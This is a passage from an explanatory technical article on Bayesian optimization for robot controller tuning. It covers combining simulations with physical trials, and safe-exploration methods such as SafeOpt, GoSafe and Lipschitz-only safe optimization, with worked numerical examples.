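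Suppose the cost function is 0.010 for controller A and 0.015 for B in simulation, but 0.040 for A and 0.020 for B on the robot. If the simulation errors are independent and have the paper's standard deviation of 0.0196, the model gives A only a 57 percent chance of being better, so a physical trial can still teach the engineer a lot. If the engineer had assumed a standard deviation of 0.001, that chance would be above 99.9 percent and a trial would seem almost pointless. The search could then settle on A, the worse controller, and correcting the effort values would barely help.

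In his thesis, Marco-Valle acknowledges that poor simulators tend to bias a search. He answers that the engineer can specify how much to trust the simulator by setting its share of the prior variance, but this only works if the engineer's estimate is roughly right. Marco-Valle suggests estimating the share from many simulations and physical experiments, which would use up the physical trials the method is meant to save.

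### Why not run all the simulations first?

The thesis also discusses the objection that if simulations take almost no time, a computer could run them all beforehand, or run them while the robot is busy. This would have been easy in the cart-pole problem. A grid of 20 values for each weight needs 400 simulations, which take less than seven minutes, and the computer could run 30 of them during each physical trial. Marco and colleagues didn't test a two-stage method, so their experiment can't show that alternating is better.

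Marco-Valle replies that the number of simulations needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters. He cites a project on a walking robot with nine parameters, for which other researchers ran 100,000 simulations of five seconds each. That took more than five days and corresponds to a grid with fewer than four values per parameter. In such a large space, it helps to simulate only parameter values chosen using the results of physical trials.

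In *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, Zhao, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2025) describe a project at Volkswagen and the Technical University of Darmstadt that tuned six parameters of a steering controller. They argue that a method that keeps requiring new simulations doesn't suit carmakers, who finish simulating before they test on the road. Their optimizer therefore searches in simulation first and then runs only physical tests, but its model still uses the simulated costs. The model treats the real cost as ρ times the simulated cost plus an error, and ρ is estimated from the data. The 2017 model is the special case ρ = 1. Estimating ρ means the model can also correct for a simulator that exaggerates every difference between controllers.

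### A humanoid that learned to walk more steadily

A group at the University of Bonn was the first to apply the method to a more complicated robot. In *Combining Simulations and Real-robot Experiments for Bayesian Optimization of Bipedal Gait Stabilization*, Rodriguez, Brandenburger and Behnke (2018) used Marco's program on a 92-centimetre humanoid. A fixed pattern of leg movements made the robot walk, and feedback corrected it when the torso tilted. The group tuned the feedback gains. In each trial, the robot stepped on the spot for three seconds and then walked forward at 0.3 metres per second. The cost function added the unwanted tilt to a penalty for very large gains.

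The group set the effort of a real walk at five times that of a simulated one and trusted its simulator far more than Marco and colleagues had. Under its prior settings, a simulation could reduce the variance of the real cost by up to 59 percent in the first search, compared with 4 percent on the cart-pole.

The first search tuned two gains for tilting the ankles, using 106 simulations and 20 real walks. The gains it found scored 9.3 (lower is better), against 13.77 for gains that experts had set by hand for the team that won its league at the RoboCup robot football competition in 2017. The second search added two gains for swinging the arms and used 271 simulations and 30 real walks. Over 15 test walks each, the new gains averaged 10.38, 36 percent lower than the experts' 16.28. The robot didn't fall in any of the 50 real walks of the two searches, because they first ruled out settings that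 made it fall in simulation.

These are good results on a difficult machine, but they don't show how many real walks the simulator saved, because the group never ran entropy search on the robot alone. It compared the two-gain search only with a simple random search, which reached a cost of 11.04 in 25 real walks and made the robot fall once. By the study's own effort values, the 106 simulations and 20 real walks took as much effort as 41 real walks, so the random search used less. The comparison with the experts favours the optimizer, because it tuned the gains for the same cost used to judge the result. The experts' gains may have suited a gait with other corrections that the group had switched off.

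### A movement with 24 parameters

Rodriguez and colleagues found their method limited in higher dimensions. Trimpe's group addressed this problem in *Simulation-Aided Policy Tuning for Black-Box Robot Learning* (He, von Rohr et al., 2025), which keeps the 2017 kernel but searches locally instead of looking for the best setting in the whole range. From the current setting, the algorithm estimates the direction in which real performance improves fastest. It takes a step once the model predicts, with at least 95 percent probability, that the step will improve performance on the robot.

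Until then, the method collects data, first in simulation. It switches to the robot when further simulations reduce the uncertainty about the direction by less than a fixed threshold. The method therefore doesn't need to be told how much effort each simulation or physical trial takes, and in effect it assumes that simulations take none.

The amount of data a step needs depends on the slope. Suppose a step helps whenever the true slope is more than half the estimated one. If the estimate is 1.13 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance of improvement is 97 percent. If the estimate is 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance is only 76 percent, although the standard deviation is a third as large. Near the optimum, where the slope is small, the simulator's error can therefore make it unclear which direction to step in.

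In the hardware experiment, a robot arm had to balance a pole while tracing a figure eight with the pole's tip in 20 seconds. An LQR controller with fixed gains kept the pole up, and the algorithm tuned 24 parameters of an additional hand movement. The table shows how many physical trials the robot needed to reach a given share of the possible improvement, averaged over five runs per method.

| Share of possible improvement | Robot only | Robot and simulator |
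|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 2 |
| 50% | 90 | 26 |
| 80% | 132 | 58 |
| 90% | 175 | 117 |

Using the simulator saved 74 trials, or about 25 minutes of movement, in reaching 80 percent. This is much stronger evidence of a saving than the cart-pole experiment, since both methods had to reach the same level of performance. However, the advantage came early, and going from 80 to 90 percent took another 59 trials with the simulator and 43 without it. The algorithm also ran far fewer simulations after eight steps, which He and colleagues attribute to the flatter slope. When they tuned the movement entirely in simulation, with 200 simulated trials, the result performed poorly on the robot.

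This success also relied on a good estimate of the simulator's error. Under the printed kernel settings, which He and colleagues chose by hand, the simulator accounts for 94 percent of the prior variance. The algorithm clearly outperformed its competitors in high dimensions in tests on artificial functions, where it knew the exact statistics of the error. In three simulated robot tasks with hand-set hyperparameters, it still improved fastest at the start, but another form of local Bayesian optimization eventually overtook it on the two tasks with the fewest parameters. He and colleagues attribute the weaker results to inaccurate hyperparameters.

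## What happened when a trial failed, and how did later methods make trials safer?

In their 2016 paper, Marco and colleagues assume that a controller can be allowed to fail during the search, either because other safety mechanisms protect the robot or because stopping a trial at a safety limit does no harm. To keep failures harmless, their early papers have an engineer first restrict the design weights to a range around the nominal ones, where controllers should be reasonably safe. On Apollo, the group also stopped any trial in which the arm exceeded its acceleration limit or the hand moved too far. A stopped trial has no meaningful average cost, so the group gave the controller a fixed penalty.

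In the 2017 cart-pole experiment, Marco and colleagues added a fallback. The nominal controller took over as soon as a trial ended or the system detected instability, and it balanced the pole until the next trial, so the search could run without anyone picking up the pole.

These measures limit the harm from a failure but don't prevent one. Unstable controllers appeared throughout the four-weight search on Apollo because entropy search kept testing distant parts of the range. The fallback also works only if the nominal controller can recover from the state the failed trial left the robot in. With Apollo's long pole, the nominal controller was itself unstable, so it couldn't have served as a fallback.

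### Why is a fixed penalty awkward?

The penalty was 3.0 in the two-weight searches on Apollo, 5.0 in the four-weight search and 0.06 for physical trials on the cart-pole. The group's rule was to set it slightly above the cost of a stable but poor controller. This requires knowing that cost, and on the cart-pole the group ran initial tests to find it.

A penalty can also make the cost jump at the edge of stability, whereas a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel assumes that similar controllers have similar costs. Suppose the prior mean and variance are both 1, the noise is negligible, and a controller crashes and gets a cost of 3. For a neighbouring controller with a covariance of 0.8, the predicted cost rises by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, to 2.6, even if that controller balances the pole well. With a penalty of 5, the prediction would be 4.2, and the search might never go near the neighbour. With a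 penalty of 1.2, it would be only 1.16, which would do little to steer the search away from the region. On Apollo, where the computer re-estimated the hyperparameters after every trial, a large jump could also make the cost seem to vary quickly everywhere.

The 2017 cart-pole search avoided part of this problem. Its prior mean equalled the penalty, so a crash didn't raise the predicted cost of neighbouring controllers. Groups working on walking robots have sometimes used the distance covered before a fall as the score, which distinguishes an early fall from a late one. But Stenger and colleagues note that designing a score that stays smooth at the border between crashes and successes can take a lot of expert knowledge.

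### Keeping every trial safe

A crash can destroy a quadrotor, so Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used safe Bayesian optimization to tune theirs in 2016. Their method is based on SafeOpt, an algorithm Yanan Sui and colleagues had published a year earlier.

The search starts from at least one controller that the engineer knows to be safe. For every other candidate, the Gaussian process gives a confidence interval:

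predicted cost ± β × standard deviation

A candidate enters the safe set only if the upper end of its interval is within the safety limit. Suppose the limit is 1.5 and a candidate has a predicted cost of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With β = 2 the upper end is 1.4, so the robot may try this controller, but β = 3 raises it to 1.6 and rules the controller out. The algorithm looks within the safe set for controllers that might be the best or whose results might enlarge the set, and runs the one with the widest interval. Each trial narrows the intervals nearby, so the safe set grows outward from the starting controller. Limits can also apply to other quantities, such as the robot's distance from an obstacle, each modeled with its own Gaussian process.

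In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig proved that, under their assumptions, the probability that every trial stays within every limit is at least 1 − δ, where the engineer chooses δ. This guarantee is much stronger than one that each trial is probably safe. A normally distributed cost exceeds its mean by more than two standard deviations about 2.3 percent of the time. If each of 46 independent trials carried that risk, the chance of at least one failure would be about 65 percent.

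This protection restricts the search. Safe Bayesian optimization has to start from a known safe controller, and Apollo's long pole had none, so the search couldn't have begun. Even with a safe start, it can't cross a band of unstable controllers to reach a better region, whereas entropy search can test a controller there. The safe method also can't run a risky trial to learn something, even if a crash would do no damage.

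### Allowing a few failures

Many robots fall between these cases, since they can tolerate a few crashes but dozens would wear them out. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that lets the engineer decide in advance how many failures to allow. A decision rule borrowed from control theory then uses that budget to adjust how much risk the search may take. The paper compares this with a child learning to ride a bike, who falls several times and learns from it.

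A failure budget limits the number of failures but doesn't rule them out. In the paper's optimization experiments, the method used its budget more efficiently than competing methods and generally came closer to the optimum. The 2026 review doesn't include the paper among its 110 hardware studies, but it cites another group's work on a climbing legged robot as an application of failure budgets.

### Learning from a crash without a penalty

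Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) removed the penalty for crashes in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*. Their cost model uses only successful trials, so crashes no longer cause jumps in the modeled cost. A second Gaussian process models a quantity g, which is related to failure and which the robot can measure when a trial succeeds. The robot fails when g exceeds a threshold c, which nobody needs to know in advance.

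A successful trial provides a noisy measurement y of g and shows that g is below c. A crash shows only that g is above c. The likelihood of each outcome expresses exactly this:

success with measurement y: N(y; g, σ²) if g ≤ c, otherwise 0

crash: 1 if g ≥ c, otherwise 0

N is the normal density and σ² is the noise variance. A crash therefore supports every value above c equally, so no one has to invent a number for it. The computer estimates c from the trials along with the other hyperparameters. An ordinary classifier, which only sorts trials into successes and failures, would discard how close a successful trial came to failing.

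To choose trials, the group multiplied each controller's expected improvement by its predicted probability of success. In the earlier example, a controller with an expected improvement of 0.115 got the trial ahead of one with 0.108. If their chances of success are 50 and 90 percent, the scores become 0.058 and 0.097, and the second controller gets the trial instead. Until a trial succeeds, the algorithm ignores the cost and selects only for a high probability of success, so it can start without a safe controller.

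The group tested the method on a four-legged robot, getting measurements of height and current only from successful jumps. The robot learned to jump significantly higher than it did with hand-tuned settings. This shows that the method works on a real machine, but we can't tell from a comparison with hand tuning how much of the gain comes from the new crash model. The method makes failures less frequent but doesn't guarantee that they won't happen.

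A simpler method keeps the single cost model and replaces the fixed penalty with a pessimistic prediction from the Gaussian process. According to Stenger and colleagues, this method combines easily with other kinds of Bayesian optimization because the acquisition function stays the same. The group's 2020 model, by contrast, needs an extra Gaussian process and, in most cases, a different acquisition function.

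### Reaching a second safe region

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, addressed the problem that SafeOpt can't leave its first safe region. SafeOpt treats a trial as something nobody can interrupt, but a robot's computer can watch the state during a trial and switch controllers before anything breaks. GoSafe therefore learns which controllers are safe from which starting states, in three stages:

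1. It runs ordinary SafeOpt from the usual starting state.
2. It varies the starting state as well, to find out from which states a known controller can keep the robot safe.
3. It tries controllers anywhere in the range. If the robot reaches the border of the states known to be safe, a backup controller takes over.

The 2017 method switched to the same nominal controller from any state, and only after signs of instability appeared. GoSafe chooses a backup controller that, according to its model, is safe from the robot's current state. An interrupted trial doesn't prove that the tested controller was bad, so GoSafe may repeat the trial once the set of safe states has grown.

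Baumann and colleagues proved that GoSafe, like SafeOpt, keeps all trials within the limits with a probability of at least 1 − δ. It also finds the best controller in the whole range to within a chosen precision, as long as that controller never takes the robot out of the region where a backup can save it.

They tested it on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a horizontal arm that a motor rotates. The algorithm tuned two gains, one for the pole's angle and one for the arm's angle, and both angles had to stay below 90 degrees. The global search began after 20 trials of ordinary SafeOpt and 100 trials to learn safe states. The backup controller took over early in most of the search's trials, but the search eventually found a second safe region containing a slightly better controller. They ran the whole algorithm several times, and the pole never dropped.

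For comparison, the group also ran expected improvement with a model of the constraint but no protection against failures. It found a similar controller after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures. GoSafe had used 120 trials before its global search even started. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the group assumed a more slowly varying cost for the faster method, which speeds up exploration. Still, avoiding every failure took at least 90 more trials. Few engineers would choose GoSafe for a pendulum that survives a fall, though 17 failures could have been very expensive on a fragile robot.

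### When do the guarantees hold?

GoSafe's proof requires a particular β, computed from an assumed bound on how complicated the unknown functions are, but in the experiment the group set β to 3. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, a 2024 paper from Trimpe's group, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues criticize such rules of thumb because using them invalidates the guarantee. To their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants up to then had used one, including the quadrotor work, where β was 2.

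One valid choice is

β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

Here K is the Gaussian process's covariance matrix, λ is its assumed noise variance, and R bounds the strength of the actual noise. B is an upper bound on the cost function's norm, which measures how complicated the function is relative to the kernel. With B = 10, δ = 0.01, a noise variance of 0.01, the matching R = 0.1 and a prior variance of 1, β is already about 14.3 after a single trial, so the intervals are about seven times as wide as with β = 2.

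Fiedler and colleagues tested the consequences on an artificial function with one parameter, running each of three versions of SafeOpt 10,000 times. With β = 2, 2,862 runs included at least one unsafe trial. With a valid β and δ = 0.01, none did. When they used the same formula but set the norm to 2.5, too low for this function, 1,338 runs included an unsafe trial, although the nominal limit was 1 percent. Because these results come from a single function, they don't predict how often a real robot would fail. The test was also favourable in one respect, because the Gaussian process used the kernel and length scale that had generated the function. On a real robot, engineers have to guess these as well as the norm.

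An engineer has no good way to find B. Mathematicians have described the norm in many ways, but Fiedler and colleagues know of none that turns realistic knowledge about a machine into a number. Choosing a very large B to be safe can make the intervals so wide that the safe set stops growing. The engineer also can't try out values of β on the robot first, because those trials would already have to be safe.

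Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Wischnewski and colleagues reported that wrong hyperparameters led to safety violations on a real autonomous race car. Many groups fix the hyperparameters before the search so that they can't drift, but this only helps if the fixed values are right.

### A safety rule without the Gaussian process

The alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, uses the Gaussian process to choose among safe trials but not to decide which trials are safe. That decision needs two numbers from the engineer. L is the fastest rate at which the cost can change with the parameters, and E is the largest possible measurement error. If a trial had a measured cost of y, a controller at distance d from it is safe if

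y + E + L × d ≤ limit

If L and E are correct, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. Wrong hyperparameters can make the search slower but not unsafe, and β becomes a setting the engineer can adjust freely. In numerical tests, the method also outperformed SafeOpt with a valid β on several classes of functions. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that it always explores the range properly, and they suspect it could fail to in unusual cases.

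L and E are both easy to interpret, but L can still be hard to find, as LQR costs show. For the system with one state variable in the 2017 kernel paper, the cost changes by at most about 2.3 per unit of gain between gains of −0.8 and −0.3, but by about 25 per unit at −1.6. A search over the range from −1.6 to −0.3 therefore needs L = 25 throughout. If the search starts at a gain of −0.5, where the cost is about 1.5, with a cost limit of 7 and no noise, the first step can be at most 5.5/25 = 0.22, even though every gain in the range is within the limit. If the range extended to the edge of stability at −1.9, no finite L would be valid, because the cost grows without bound there.

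In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe make the case for the Lipschitz method to control engineers. The 2026 review calls finding L "not trivial" and suggests using a sensitivity analysis or a simulator. A simulator that makes the cost look flatter than it is would give too small an L, which could again lead to unsafe trials. Johanna Menn and colleagues have used the method to tune a car's steering controller.

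### Safe tuning in practice

Of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, 16 used safe exploration and only 5 modelled crashes. The review lists the 2016 work on Apollo among the studies without extensions, so a study without a crash model may still have had crashes and penalized them. Researchers used the safe methods on quadrotors, legged robots, race cars and a free-electron laser, among other machines.

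A controller that is safe on a new machine may become unsafe as the machine wears. In 2024, Holzapfel and colleagues combined safe exploration with a method that adapts when the system changes, and used the combination to tune a quadcopter's position controller. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* lists another source of safety, the properties that a tuned controller inherits from its structure. For LQR, these properties hold only for the nominal model, as the crashes on Apollo showed.

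Fiedler and colleagues accept that methods that learn from crashes suit robots that can survive them, because bolder exploration can lead to a better final controller. They reserve SafeOpt and their own method for cases where even one failure is unacceptable. According to the 2026 review, researchers should define these different meanings of safety more clearly. Most hardware studies of safe Bayesian optimization still fix β and the hyperparameters in advance, according to the review, and researchers should show how engineers can determine these values before the first trial on a system that is not a laboratory device.
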